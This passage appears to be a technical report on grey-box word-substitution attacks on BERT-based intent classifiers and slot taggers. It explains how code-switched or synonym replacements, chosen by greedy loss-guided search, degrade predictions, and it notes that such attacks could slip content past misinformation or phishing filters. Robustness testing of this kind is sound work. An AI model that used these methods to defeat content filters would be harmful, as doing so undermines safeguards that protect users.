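# Grey-box word-substitution attacks on intent classifiers and slot taggers

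## Intent classifiers, slot taggers and what an attacker can see

Voice and chat assistants use an intent classifier and a slot tagger to turn a user's request into something a program can act on. The classifier labels what the user wants (the intent), such as finding a flight. The tagger marks the words that carry the details (the slots), such as the departure city. *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues, 2019) describes an assistant in which the intent determines which service the software calls and the slots become the arguments of the call.

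In a word-substitution attack, the attacker replaces a word or phrase in the request with a synonym or translation that should preserve its meaning, then checks whether the model still predicts the right labels. In a grey-box attack, as the term is used here, the attacker can also see how much probability the model gives those labels, and keeps the replacements that lower it. Birshert and Artemova (2021), in *Call Larisa Ivanovna*, attacked multilingual models this way, replacing words in air-travel requests with translations to imitate code-switching, the mixing of languages common among bilingual speakers.

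### One request and its labels

Take the request "show departures from atlanta for american". It comes from ATIS, a collection of questions about air travel that dates from the early 1990s, and Xu, Haider and Mansour (2020), in *End-to-End Slot Alignment and Recognition for Cross-Lingual NLU*, use it to illustrate MultiATIS++, their translation of ATIS into other languages. The intent is "flight". There are two slots, a departure city with the value "atlanta" and an airline with the value "american". The dataset records them word by word, in BIO labels:

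| Word | Label |
|---|---|
| show | O |
| departures | O |
| from | O |
| atlanta | B-fromloc.city_name |
| for | O |
| american | B-airline_name |

B marks the first word of a slot value, I marks each further word of the same value, and O marks a word outside any slot. Both values here are one word long, so no I appears. If the user had asked about Las Vegas, "las" would be tagged B-fromloc.city_name and "vegas" I-fromloc.city_name.

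The words tagged O together form the carrier phrase. They contain no slot values, but the tagger uses them to decide how to label those values. For example, "from" marks Atlanta as the departure city rather than the destination. An attacker can therefore make the tagger mislabel a slot value without changing the value itself.

### The joint model and its loss

Developers once trained the two predictors separately or ran them in sequence, where a mistake in the first could cause errors in the second. *A survey of joint intent detection and slot-filling models* (Weld, Huang and colleagues, 2021) traces the move to joint models, which make both predictions in one network. In a typical joint model, an encoder turns the utterance into a vector (a list of numbers) for each word and another for the whole sentence. One output layer converts the sentence vector into probabilities over the intents,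 and a second converts each word's vector into probabilities over the slot labels.

In *BERT for Joint Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, Chen, Zhuo and Wang (2019) built such a model on BERT, a language model that Google pretrained on books and Wikipedia. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so if an attacker substitutes a rare word, the model predicts its slot label from the first piece alone. Birshert and Artemova's models also predict both intents and slot labels, but they are built on multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, encoders pretrained on text in about a hundred languages.

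Training pushes down the loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct labels. For an utterance $x$ of $n$ words, with correct intent $y^{I}$ and correct slot labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the usual form is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y^{I} \mid x) \; - \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x).$$

Xu, Haider and Mansour add the intent and slot terms in this way. Chen and colleagues train their model to maximise the product of the intent's probability and the probabilities of all the slot labels, which is equivalent because the negative logarithm of a product is the sum of the negative logarithms. Some models weight the two terms. *GL-GIN* (2021), a model for requests with several intents, multiplies the intent loss by one constant and the slot loss by another. Birshert and Artemova give no formula for their loss.

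Suppose a joint model gives the correct labels for the Atlanta request the probabilities in the second column below. An attacker then replaces "departures" with its German equivalent, "Abflüge". All the probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Correct label | Probability, original | Loss term | Probability, altered | Loss term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intent: flight | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.85 | 0.163 |
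| show: O | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| departures / Abflüge: O | 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| from: O | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| atlanta: B-fromloc.city_name | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.75 | 0.288 |
| for: O | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| american: B-airline_name | 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.30 | 1.204 |
| **Loss** | | **0.74** | | **1.79** |

The loss more than doubles, so the attacker keeps the German word. The probability the model assigns to the entire correct parse falls from about 48% to about 17%. Four fifths of the rise in loss comes from "american", which the attacker did not change.

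### Three scores, and how one slot spoils a parse

Suppose also that the altered request leads the model to label "american" as a destination city, with probability 0.60. How bad that is depends on the score.

Intent accuracy is the share of utterances whose intent the model gets right. The model still predicts "flight", so its intent accuracy is unchanged.

Slot F1 compares predicted slot values with correct ones. Precision $P$ is the share of predicted values that are correct, recall $R$ is the share of correct values that the model found, and

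$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The model predicted two values and got one right, and it found one of the two correct values, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. In practice, researchers pool the counts over a whole test set before computing the score (micro-averaging) and leave out the O labels. Weld and colleagues report that most papers count a value as correct only if every word of it is right. A model that finds "las" but misses "vegas" then gets no credit for the city. A minority of papers count word by word, which would give the model partial credit, so their F1 scores are not comparable with the rest.

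Semantic accuracy, or exact match, is the share of utterances in which the intent and every slot label, including the O labels, are right. The altered request scores zero, although the model got the intent and five of the six word labels right. This score matters most to users, because an assistant that mistakes the airline for a destination will run the wrong search. Einolghozati and colleagues call it "of paramount importance" for this kind of system.

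Small error rates add up under such a strict rule. If its errors were independent, a tagger that labels 99% of words correctly would get all of a ten-word request right only about 90% of the time. On the ordinary ATIS test set of 893 utterances, with no attack, Chen and colleagues' model reached 97.5% intent accuracy and a slot F1 of 96.1, but a semantic accuracy of 88.2%. That means roughly 22 utterances had the wrong intent and about 105 had at least one error in the intent or the slots, so most of the failures were slot errors under a correct intent.

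Intent accuracy on ATIS also overstates how good a model is. About 75% of the samples share a single intent, according to Weld and colleagues, so a classifier that always predicted that intent would score about 75%. A few utterances have two intents, and some researchers accept either one as correct while others require both. A difference of a few tenths of a point between two papers may therefore come only from how they scored these utterances.

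### Levels of access

How an attacker finds harmful replacements depends on what the model reveals.

| The attacker sees | What that allows |
|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Calculating how a small change to each input vector would move the loss |
| Loss or output probabilities | Trying a replacement and reading off how far it moved the model towards an error |
| Predicted labels only | Learning whether a replacement caused an error, but not whether it came close |
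| Nothing (no queries) | Attacking a substitute model and hoping that the altered inputs fool the target too |

An attacker with only the access in the bottom row can still succeed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), describes how researchers got past Proofpoint's commercial email filter by training a copy of the model and applying what they learned from it to the real one.

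The second row puts loss and probabilities together because anyone who knows the correct labels can compute the loss from the probabilities. With the 18 intents and 84 slot types of MultiATIS++, a joint model outputs 18 probabilities for the Atlanta request as a whole and up to 169 for each word (a B and an I label for every slot type, plus O), a little over a thousand in total. The attacker adds up the negative logarithms of seven of them, one for the correct intent and one for the correct label of each word. This gives the loss in the formula above without using the model's weights or gradients. If the developer weighted the intent and slot parts of the loss differently, an attacker who does not know those weights can still compute each part and choose their own.

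The attacker cannot always calculate the loss from the probabilities a model returns. Some taggers end in a conditional random field, a layer that scores the sequence of labels as a whole. For these, the attacker needs the probability of the whole sequence, which can't be calculated from the separate word probabilities. The attacker also needs at least the probability of the correct label, but some commercial services for language models return only the few highest probabilities, as *Diff Mining* (2026), a paper on auditing fine-tuned models, points out. If the correct label is missing from a list of five, the attacker learns only that its probability is no higher than the fifth, which sets a minimum for the loss.

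### What "grey-box" means

The usual name for the top row is white-box. Below it the names stop agreeing.

Birshert and Artemova call an attack grey-box if it has access to the model's predicted probabilities and loss values. They cite *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) for this definition, but that paper defines the term differently. Its grey-box attack is a text generator that needs full access to the target model during training and then writes altered sentences without querying it. The paper classes attacks that query the target's probabilities as black-box, such as TextFooler, which replaces English words with synonyms.

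*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TextFooler, also calls the attack black-box. The attacker knows nothing of the architecture, parameters or training data but receives a confidence score with every prediction. *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street* (Tan and Joty, 2021) applies the term even more broadly, to a search for the mixed-language sentence that maximises the target model's loss. This is very close to what Birshert and Artemova do. By contrast, *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) classifies attacks as white-box if they use gradients, grey-box if they use output scores and black-box if they use only final predictions, which makes TextFooler grey-box.

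Later work still defines "grey-box" in different ways. Under NIST's definition, a grey-box attacker might know the model's architecture but not its parameters, while an attacker who only queries for confidence scores runs a "score-based" black-box attack. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also uses the term for knowledge of the architecture, or of the model's intermediate features. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025), the grey-box attacker knows how the developer fine-tuned the model and on how much data, and has some similar data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025), a survey of attacks that reveal whether a given record was in the training data, argues that some research described as black-box is really grey-box. *Diff Mining* uses the term much as Birshert and Artemova do, for a method that needs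 the model's output probabilities but none of its internals.

A reader can learn very little from the word "grey-box" alone, so it is safer to check what each attack reads from the model. From here on, a grey-box attack is one that reads the model's loss or output probabilities but not its weights or gradients, whatever its authors call it. TextFooler and the attacks of Tan and Joty are grey-box in this sense, but the generator of Xu and colleagues is not, because its training needs the target's gradients.

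### Who runs such an attack

The people who can see a model's loss and the correct labels are mostly those who built it. A developer uses the loss in training and has a test set with the correct labels. An outsider who types requests into a finished assistant typically sees only what it does in response. The outsider knows what they meant, but may not know that the developer labels a departure city "fromloc.city_name".

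Developers also have the clearest motive for running these attacks. Einolghozati and colleagues, most of them at Facebook Assistant, wanted to know why rewording a question about the weather or an alarm could change their model's answer. Birshert and Artemova had no large collection of real code-switched requests to an assistant, so they attacked their models with synthetic ones. They propose treating the scores under attack as a lower bound on the models' performance with real bilingual speakers.

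An adversary has less to gain here, because someone who confuses a flight assistant with their own request mostly gets the wrong flights. The incentive is stronger when a classifier filters out harmful content. Tan and Joty warn that their attacks could get a message past a misinformation detector while multilingual readers still understand it. Real adversaries may not bother with a loss-guided search, however. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, with no sign of optimisation.

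## Choosing replacement words and keeping the slot labels correct

Before an attack can use the loss, it needs candidate words or phrases to replace an original word. Each candidate should mean the same as the original in that particular sentence, and the tester has to know which slot labels the new words should get. Otherwise, the loss may rise because the correct labels have changed or because the tester recorded them wrongly, and the tester may mistake this for a model error.

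Birshert and Artemova take replacement words from another language. The attack keeps the request's sentence frame in one language, the matrix language, and inserts words from a second, the embedded language. They either translate each word on its own or look up its counterpart in a translation of the whole sentence.

### Translating one word at a time

The word-level attack translates single words with M2M-100, a Facebook model that translates directly between 100 languages. In the one printed example, "What are the flights from las vegas to ontario" becomes "what sind die flights from las vegas to ontario". "Sind" is German for "are", and "die" is the German "the" for plural nouns such as "flights". Someone who speaks both languages would easily understand this sentence. The attack changed only the carrier phrase, so the labels for Las Vegas and Ontario still apply.

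"Die" fits partly by luck. German has several words for "the", and the right one depends on the noun that follows, which is missing when the translator is given only the English word. Ambiguous words are a bigger problem. In "book a flight", the right German verb is "buchen", but "book" on its own could equally be translated as the noun "Buch". Birshert and Artemova acknowledge that the method ignores context and ambiguity. Their lower bound is therefore rough, and mistranslations can push it well below what the model would really score.

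A bilingual dictionary has the same weakness. *CoSDA-ML* (2020), a method for making mixed-language training data, replaces randomly chosen words with dictionary translations and does not guarantee that they fit the context. Some of this noise may be tolerable in training data, but in a test every wrong translation can look like a model error.

Tan and Joty's word-level attack, PolyGloss, checks word sense by translating the whole sentence first and then discarding any dictionary candidate that does not appear in the translation. For "book a flight", the German sentence would contain "buchen" and not "Buch", so PolyGloss would discard "Buch". This check assumes that a sentence rarely uses the same word in two senses. It requires a translation but no linguistic annotation.

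The filter also rejects good candidates, because dictionaries list only some forms of a word. If a Portuguese dictionary gives "encontrar" (to find) and the translated request has the polite imperative "encontre", the two don't match and "find" loses its only candidate. This is probably common. PolyGloss uses the MUSE dictionaries, which were compiled automatically. *Don't Forget the Long Tail!* (2019) compared the MUSE test dictionaries for four Romance languages with full tables of word forms. For the words they contained, the dictionaries covered on average 53% of noun forms, 37% of adjective forms and only 3% of verb forms.

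Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard (2019), in *Lost in Evaluation*, audited the MUSE test dictionaries for five other languages and found that a quarter of the entries were proper nouns. They also examined 125 English words that one translation system appeared to mistranslate into Bulgarian while another translated them correctly. In 73% of these cases, the first system's answer was a valid translation missing from the dictionary, usually another form of a listed word.

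Filtering weakened PolyGloss. Tan and Joty tested it on a task in which the model classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. With thirteen languages, the unfiltered attack cut the accuracy of the large XLM-RoBERTa model from 81.1% to 6.1%, and the filtered attack cut it to 28.3%. Tan and Joty thought this gap was more likely to have arisen because the filter left too few candidates, about one per language for each word, than because the unfiltered attack had relied heavily on wrong translations. When they kept the filter but used thirty-one languages, accuracy fell to 8.8%. An attack can therefore do great damage with filtered translations if it has enough of them, though the result doesn't show how much of the unfiltered attack's damage came from wrong translations. A tester with a single embedded language can't make up the shortage by adding languages.

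### Taking words from a translated sentence

MultiATIS++ already contains every request in several languages, so Birshert and Artemova don't need the dictionary. For each English word, their phrase-level attack uses the corresponding word or words in the translated request. They find these pairs with awesome-align, a word aligner that Dou and Neubig (2021) introduced in *Word Alignment by Fine-tuning Embeddings on Parallel Corpora*.

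The aligner runs both sentences through multilingual BERT and takes a vector for each word from one of its middle layers. The similarity $S_{ij}$ of English word $i$ and foreign word $j$ is the dot product of their vectors. The aligner then converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1, once across the foreign words for each English word and once across the English words for each foreign word. It links the pair if both shares exceed a threshold $c$:

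$$\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{S_{ik}}} > c \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{S_{kj}}} > c.$$

Dou and Neubig set $c$ to 0.001 for this version. The calculation runs on BERT's word pieces, and two words count as aligned if any piece of one aligns with any piece of the other.

The phrase-level example in Birshert and Artemova's paper replaces some words of an English request with Portuguese ones. "Please find flights available from kansas city to newark" becomes "encontre find flights disponíveis from kansas city para newark". "Disponíveis" ("available") and "para" ("to") are correct, but "encontre" means "find", so the aligner has matched "please" with the wrong word. The altered request amounts to "find find flights available from kansas city to newark", which is clumsy but still readable. The correct labels don't change, because both "please" and "encontre" lie outside any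 slot.

The paper does not print the full Portuguese request, so the cause of the error is uncertain. The translator may have dropped "please". The shares for an English word must add up to 1 even when the translation has no counterpart for it, so some foreign word always gets a sizeable share. Requiring both directions to agree should remove most such links, but a threshold of one in a thousand is easy to pass.

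Misplaced translations are more common in some languages than in others. Dou and Neubig measured alignment error, which is zero when the aligner's links match those of human annotators. One version of their aligner, trained on several language pairs at once, had an error of 4.4% when matching English with French, 13.6% with Chinese, 15.3% with German, 22.6% with Romanian and 37.9% with Japanese. They did not test Portuguese or Spanish. The figures are only roughly comparable because annotators drew the links differently across test sets, but an attack with Japanese words probably contains many more misplaced translations than one with French words.

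Tan and Joty found similar errors in Bumblebee, their phrase-level attack, which uses a different aligner. The aligner often paired the English "the" with 的, a Chinese particle that marks possession, and it did better when the two languages had similar word order. They recommend the aligner's more conservative setting because the other setting produces more candidates but noisier ones.

"Phrase-level" means different things in the two papers. Bumblebee extracts whole phrases and swaps them as units. Birshert and Artemova's algorithm goes through the English words one by one, and inserts several foreign words only where the aligner linked them all to the same English word. Replacing word by word can cause repetition. For example, "flight number" is one word in German, "Flugnummer", and if the aligner links both English words to it, replacing both gives "Flugnummer Flugnummer".

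### Synonyms and predictions in the same language

A tester who wants to stay in English has three common sources of replacement words. The oldest is WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that groups words by sense. One group contains both "flight" and "escape", so a tester who accepts any listed synonym may turn a search for flights into a search for escapes. WordNet also stores base forms, which the tester has to inflect again. It has no prepositions, so it offers no candidates for "from" and "to", which the tagger uses to distinguish the departure city from the destination.

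The second source is a space of word vectors, in which nearby words serve as candidates. Ordinary vectors place words close together if they appear in similar contexts, so antonyms such as "cheap" and "expensive" can end up close together. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) corrects this by using lists of known synonyms and antonyms to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart, while trying to keep each word near its original neighbours. The procedure takes less than two minutes on a laptop. According to *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017), which proposes a successor, counter-fitting moves each pair without considering how the two words then relate to other words.

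Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021), in *Breaking BERT*, used counter-fitted vectors to attack models that mark names in text. They accepted at most 50 neighbours per word, each with a similarity of at least 0.5. A looser threshold would have allowed "forfeited" for "bought" and "dustpan" for "cat". Even with the 0.5 threshold, the candidates for "surfed" in "surfed the Internet" included "paddled" as well as "googled". Some neighbours were not English, so "number" became "nombre". In a phrase about competing for a UN post, "vie" became "existence" because "vie" is French for "life". A part-of-speech check still allowed "openness" for "open".

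The third source is a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it. Its candidates usually fit the sentence, but they may not preserve the meaning of the original word. For example, if "from" is hidden in "show flights from atlanta", "to" fits just as well. Atlanta is then the destination, so a tagger that changes the label of "atlanta" is correct.

Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues give a milder example in *Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement*. In a sentence about Ronaldo playing nine matches against Manchester United, they accept "games" for "matches" but reject "for" in place of "against". The rejected substitution changes the sentence's meaning, though Ronaldo is still a person and Manchester United still an organisation. A substitution can more easily make a flight assistant's labels wrong, because they record a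 city's role as well as identifying it as a city.

Replacing a word near a name can also change the name's correct label. In *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition*, Chen, Neves and Solorio (2023) show that replacing "rackets" with "guidance" next to "Wilson" can turn the maker of tennis equipment into a person. They also tried replacing words around names with WordNet synonyms and with predictions from RoBERTa, a masked language model. The predictions lowered the tagger's F1 much more but left the sentences less similar to the originals, so the larger drop may come partly from changes in meaning.

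### Moving the slot labels

Replacement can change the number of words, so the BIO labels need repair. Birshert and Artemova use a function called ExtendSlotLabels, which takes the original word's label and the number of words replacing it. They do not print the function, but those two inputs are enough for a consistent rule. If the original word is labelled O, all its replacements are labelled O. If it is labelled B, the first replacement is labelled B and any others I. If it is labelled I, all its replacements are labelled I, because the slot value has already begun.

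Suppose an attacker puts Spanish words into "show nonstop flights from new york to newark", replacing "nonstop" with "sin escalas" (without stops) and "new" with "nueva":

| Original | Label | Altered | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| show | O | show | O |
| nonstop | B-flight_stop | sin | B-flight_stop |
| | | escalas | I-flight_stop |
| flights | O | flights | O |
| from | O | from | O |
| new | B-fromloc.city_name | nueva | B-fromloc.city_name |
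| york | I-fromloc.city_name | york | I-fromloc.city_name |
| to | O | to | O |
| newark | B-toloc.city_name | newark | B-toloc.city_name |

If the tester had copied the old label to both new words, the answer key would contain B-flight_stop twice and so list "sin" and "escalas" as two separate values, making four values in all. A model that labelled the request correctly would predict three values, two of which match the key. Precision would be 2/3, recall 1/2 and slot F1 0.57, and the request would fail on semantic accuracy, even though the model had made no mistake.

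The table also shows a partial change that happens to work, because "Nueva York" is the Spanish name of the city. Partial changes often fail. For example, replacing only the second word of "kansas city" with the Portuguese "cidade" leaves the labels B and I formally correct but produces a name that hardly anyone would use. Similarly, a word-by-word translator may turn the airline "american" from the Atlanta request into the German adjective "amerikanisch", which is not the name of an airline.

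Treating each slot value as a unit avoids half-translated names. Krishnan, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Multilingual Code-Switching for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Intent Prediction and Slot Filling*, cut requests into chunks along the BIO labels, send each chunk to Google's translator in a randomly chosen language, and label however many words come back. In their example, "round trip", labelled B and I, becomes a single Punjabi word with one B label. A rule that handles one word at a time could not do this, because deleting "round" and replacing "trip" would leave an I with no B before it. The chunk is still translated without its context, and the Punjabi word, ਸੈਰ, is closer to "outing" than to a return journey.

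In the same example, "Philadelphia" becomes "Филадельфия", its Russian spelling, and keeps its label. Translated city names normally do, because the label describes the name's role rather than its language. But the label in Krishnan and colleagues' figure marks Philadelphia as a departure city, although it follows "to". This is apparently a misprint, and it appears in both the English and the mixed version, as any annotation error would when labels are transferred.

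A correct label also doesn't guarantee that the assistant can use the value. Slot F1 counts "nueva york" as correct if the tagger finds it, but doesn't measure whether the flight search software can recognise it as New York.

### Changing the carrier phrase or the slot value

Birshert and Artemova's attacks go through every word of a request, so their scores combine damage from changing slot values with damage from changing the carrier phrase, which is the wording around those values. Both printed examples change only the carrier phrase. Such a change tests whether the tagger can still use the surrounding words, and the correct labels stay the same as long as the meaning does. Changing a slot value tests whether the tagger recognises an unfamiliar value. The replacement value does not have to be a synonym, because replacing "atlanta" with "boston" changes the flight the user wants but not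 the label.

Dirkson and colleagues treated the two separately in attacks on named-entity taggers, which use BIO labels to mark the names of people, places, diseases and so on but do not predict intent. They trained BERT three times on each of four datasets and attacked up to 500 test sentences per dataset. They made a separate altered sentence for each name that the tagger had originally labelled correctly.

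The context attack left all names unchanged and replaced other words with their neighbours in counter-fitted word embeddings, starting with the words whose deletion most lowered the model's score for the correct label. Each replacement had to keep the part of speech, and the new sentence needed an automatic similarity score of at least 0.8 against the original. The attack read the model's raw output scores, so it is grey-box by this report's definition, though the paper calls it black-box. An attack counted as a full success if the tagger mislabelled the whole name, and as a partial success if it mislabelled at least half but not all of it. For instance, changing "bought" to "purchased" in "The Republic of China bought flowers" led a tagger to mark only "China" as a place.

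The entity attack left the context unchanged and tried up to 50 names of the same type in place of the original. It succeeded if any replacement caused an error and the resulting sentence passed the similarity check.

| Dataset | Context attack, full success | Context attack, partial success | Entity attack, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 (news) | 36.3% | 51.0% | 97.5% |
| W-NUT 2017 (online discussions) | 42.2% | 51.6% | 89.5% |
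| BC5CDR (diseases and chemicals) | 38.8% | 45.9% | 99.4% |
| NCBI (diseases) | 20.2% | 29.3% | 99.2% |

The context attack caused errors on 87% and 94% of names in the two general datasets, although more than half of these errors were partial. Replacing one word was enough to fool BERT in more than 75% of cases, and to fool two versions of BERT trained on scientific text in between 65% and 76%. The harmful changes usually fell within a word or two of the name and often involved a verb. Rare synonyms, such as "salubrious" for "healthy", were particularly harmful. When the attack did not replace words in order of importance, its rate of full success on the news data fell from about 37% to under 10%.

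The entity attack succeeded almost every time, but the attacker had up to 50 tries, so the results do not show that almost any new name defeats BERT. If each replacement had only a 7% chance of fooling the tagger, independently of the others, at least one of 50 would work about 97% of the time. On every dataset except the news data, the successful replacements were significantly rarer in the training data than the names they replaced, which suggests that the taggers relied partly on names they had already seen. Some substitutions were odd, such as replacing "U.S." with Tavildara, a village in Tajikistan, because both counted as locations.

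Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues found the same ordering with a different design. They replaced names with others from the same category in Wikidata, an online knowledge base, and replaced context words with words from a language model. They then chose among the altered sentences by similarity to the original. On OntoNotes, a corpus with 18 types of name, a BERT tagger's F1 fell from 90.3 to 79.6 when they changed only the context, to 51.1 when they changed only the names, and to 47.5 when they changed both.

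## Using the model's loss to decide which replacements to keep

Even a short request has many altered versions once the tester has candidate replacements for its words. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compares ways of searching through these versions and gives their number as $(T+1)^W - 1$ for a text of $W$ words with $T$ candidates for each. A ten-word request has 1,023 altered versions with one candidate per word and more than a million with three. The tester needs a rule for ranking these versions and usually a way to avoid trying them all.

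### The objective

Tan and Joty rank altered sentences by the model's loss. If $A$ is the set of allowed alterations and $\mathcal{L}(a, y)$ is the model's loss on an alteration $a$ whose correct label is $y$, the attack looks for

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \mathcal{L}(a, y),$$

the alteration with the highest loss. When the model classifies a pair of sentences, $y$ is a single label. For a joint model, $y$ is the intent together with the slot labels of the altered request. If the loss simply adds up the intent and slot terms, the winner is the version for which the model gives the lowest probability to the entire correct parse.

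Choosing replacements by the model's loss lowers accuracy far more than choosing them at random. Tan and Joty tested both methods on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with phrases from fourteen languages inserted into English. Random replacement lowered the accuracy of the large XLM-RoBERTa model from 79.9% to 75.0%, while choosing replacements by loss lowered it to 8.2%.

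The model may still label the version with the highest loss correctly. A nine-word request has ten correct labels, including the intent. If the model gives each of them a probability of 0.60 in one version, the total loss is 5.1, but every prediction is right because no other label can have more than 0.40. In a second version, the model might give nine of the correct labels 0.99 and the tenth only 0.30, with 0.60 going to a wrong label. The loss is then 1.3, but the parse is wrong. A search for the highest loss would choose the first version. The loss is still a useful guide because it can rise well before any error appears.

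### One pass through the request

Birshert and Artemova use a greedy search, which takes the best option at each step and never goes back:

1. Compute the loss of the original request.
2. Put the word positions in random order.
3. At the next position, compute the loss of the current request with each candidate in place.
4. If the highest of these losses is at least as high as the current loss, make that replacement and update the slot labels and the current loss. Otherwise leave the word alone.
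5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every position has had its turn, then return the request.

Their prose describes keeping a replacement if it increases the loss, but the printed algorithm also accepts ties.

Suppose an attacker has one German candidate for each word of "show cheap flights tomorrow": "zeige", "billige", "Flüge" and "morgen". The model's loss on the original request is 0.20. All losses in this example are invented.

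| Word | Request tried | Loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| flights | show cheap Flüge tomorrow | 0.35 | keep |
| tomorrow | show cheap Flüge morgen | 0.30 | reject |
| cheap | show billige Flüge tomorrow | 0.90 | keep |
| show | zeige billige Flüge tomorrow | 0.90 | keep (tie) |

The search returns "zeige billige Flüge tomorrow", with a loss of 0.90. If it visits the same four words in another order, it ends somewhere else:

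| Word | Request tried | Loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| tomorrow | show cheap flights morgen | 0.25 | keep |
| cheap | show billige flights morgen | 0.60 | keep |
| flights | show billige Flüge morgen | 1.40 | keep |
| show | zeige billige Flüge morgen | 1.30 | reject |

This time the loss reaches 1.40. The first search tried "morgen" while "cheap" was still in English, and the substitution lowered the loss. After "billige" replaced "cheap", "morgen" would have raised the loss from 0.90 to 1.40, but the first search did not go back to try it again.

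The outcome for a given request can therefore change from run to run. A tester can fix the random order so that others can repeat the result, or try several orders and keep the highest loss. Trying another order takes few queries because both of Birshert and Artemova's attacks offer only one candidate per position. A pass over a ten-word request takes 11 queries, one for the original and one for each word.

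A reimplementation of the search can also mishandle word positions, because the printed algorithm lists them only once, at the start. If "nonstop" becomes "sin escalas" and the program stores this as two separate words, every later word shifts by one position, and the program may then translate the wrong word. Storing the whole replacement in the original word's position until the search ends avoids this.

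### What a single pass adds and misses

The search never checks whether the model has made an error. In the first example, the model might already have mislabelled the request after "billige" was substituted, but the search would still have replaced "show". Most of the methods that Yoo and colleagues compared stop as soon as the prediction is wrong, which limits the number of changes. Birshert and Artemova wanted to imitate code-switching, so they had less reason to stop early, but their altered requests don't show how few replacements would have caused an error.

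Accepting ties adds changes that don't help the attack, such as "zeige" in the first example. Exact ties between two different sentences are probably rare, because computers calculate losses to many decimal places. Ties are more common when a word has the same spelling in both languages, like "boston", so the replacement leaves the sentence unchanged. But the rule also accepts a rise of 0.0001, which is just as harmless to the model. Requiring a minimum rise would keep more of the original words.

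The attack accepts any replacement that doesn't lower the loss, but it still doesn't translate every word it could. In the printed example "what sind die flights from las vegas to ontario", seven of the nine words remain English. Each of those seven therefore either had no different translation or had one that lowered the loss when the search tried it.

The search can also miss replacements that do damage only in combination. Suppose an attacker has Portuguese candidates for the two prepositions in "flights from boston to denver". With only one of them translated, the tagger can still use the other to work out which city is which. With both translated, it loses track:

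| Request | Loss (invented) |
|---|---|
| flights from boston to denver | 0.20 |
| flights de boston to denver | 0.18 |
| flights from boston para denver | 0.19 |
| flights de boston para denver | 1.10 |

Whichever preposition the search tries first, its translation lowers the loss, so the search rejects it. The search then tries the other translation on its own and rejects that too. Trying more random orders therefore doesn't help.

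*Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) reports a similar failure in software that infers a program from input-output examples, some of which an attacker corrupts. In two groups of tasks where no single edit was enough, an exhaustive search over the candidate edits found successful pairs, while greedy search found none. The first edit could look harmless until the second was in place. Birshert and Artemova's rule for ties would help if the first edit left the loss exactly unchanged, because the search would accept it and could then find the second. It doesn't help if the first edit lowers the loss, as each preposition does here.

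This weakens Birshert and Artemova's suggestion that scores under attack are a lower bound on performance with real bilingual speakers. A greedy search may miss the most damaging version of a sentence among those it is allowed to produce, so a better search could lower the score further. Mistranslations make the score lower than it should be, and a tester who sees only the final score can't tell how large either effect is.

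### Weighting the intent and the slots

The relative weights of the intent and slot parts of the loss influence which replacements the search keeps. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the weights, the search tries to raise

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{intent}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{slots}}.$$

Suppose a replacement makes the model surer of the correct intent but less sure of the slots:

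| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Intent loss | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Slot loss | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Total with equal weights | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Total with the intent counted twice | 1.60 | 1.40 |

With equal weights, the search keeps the replacement, although the probability of the correct intent has risen from about 55% to 74%. If the intent loss has twice the weight, the search rejects it. An attack on the combined loss may therefore leave intent accuracy higher than an attack on the intent loss alone would. To measure how far each score can fall, a tester should run a separate search for each task, with the other task's weight set to zero.

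Equal weights don't necessarily give the two outputs equal influence. A nine-word request has one intent term and nine slot terms, so a plain sum gives the search more ways to raise the loss through the slots. Some programs average the slot terms instead, which is the default in the machine-learning library PyTorch. In this example, averaging cuts each slot label's influence to a ninth.

The choice between summing and averaging also matters when a replacement is longer than the original. Suppose the tagger gives the correct label of "nonstop" a probability of 0.90, and does the same for each word in "sin escalas". The slot terms for this value add up to 0.105 before the change and 0.211 after it. If nothing else changes, a search that uses the sum keeps the longer phrase, even though the probability of the correct label is still 0.90 for every word. Averaging removes this advantage but can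 put longer phrases at a disadvantage, because an extra word that is easy to label lowers the average.

Birshert and Artemova's paper gives no formula for the loss, so it leaves these choices open. Under their attacks, slot scores fell much further than intent accuracy. Slot predictions may be easier to disrupt, but the search may also have favored replacements that disrupt them.

### Beam search in PolyGloss and Bumblebee

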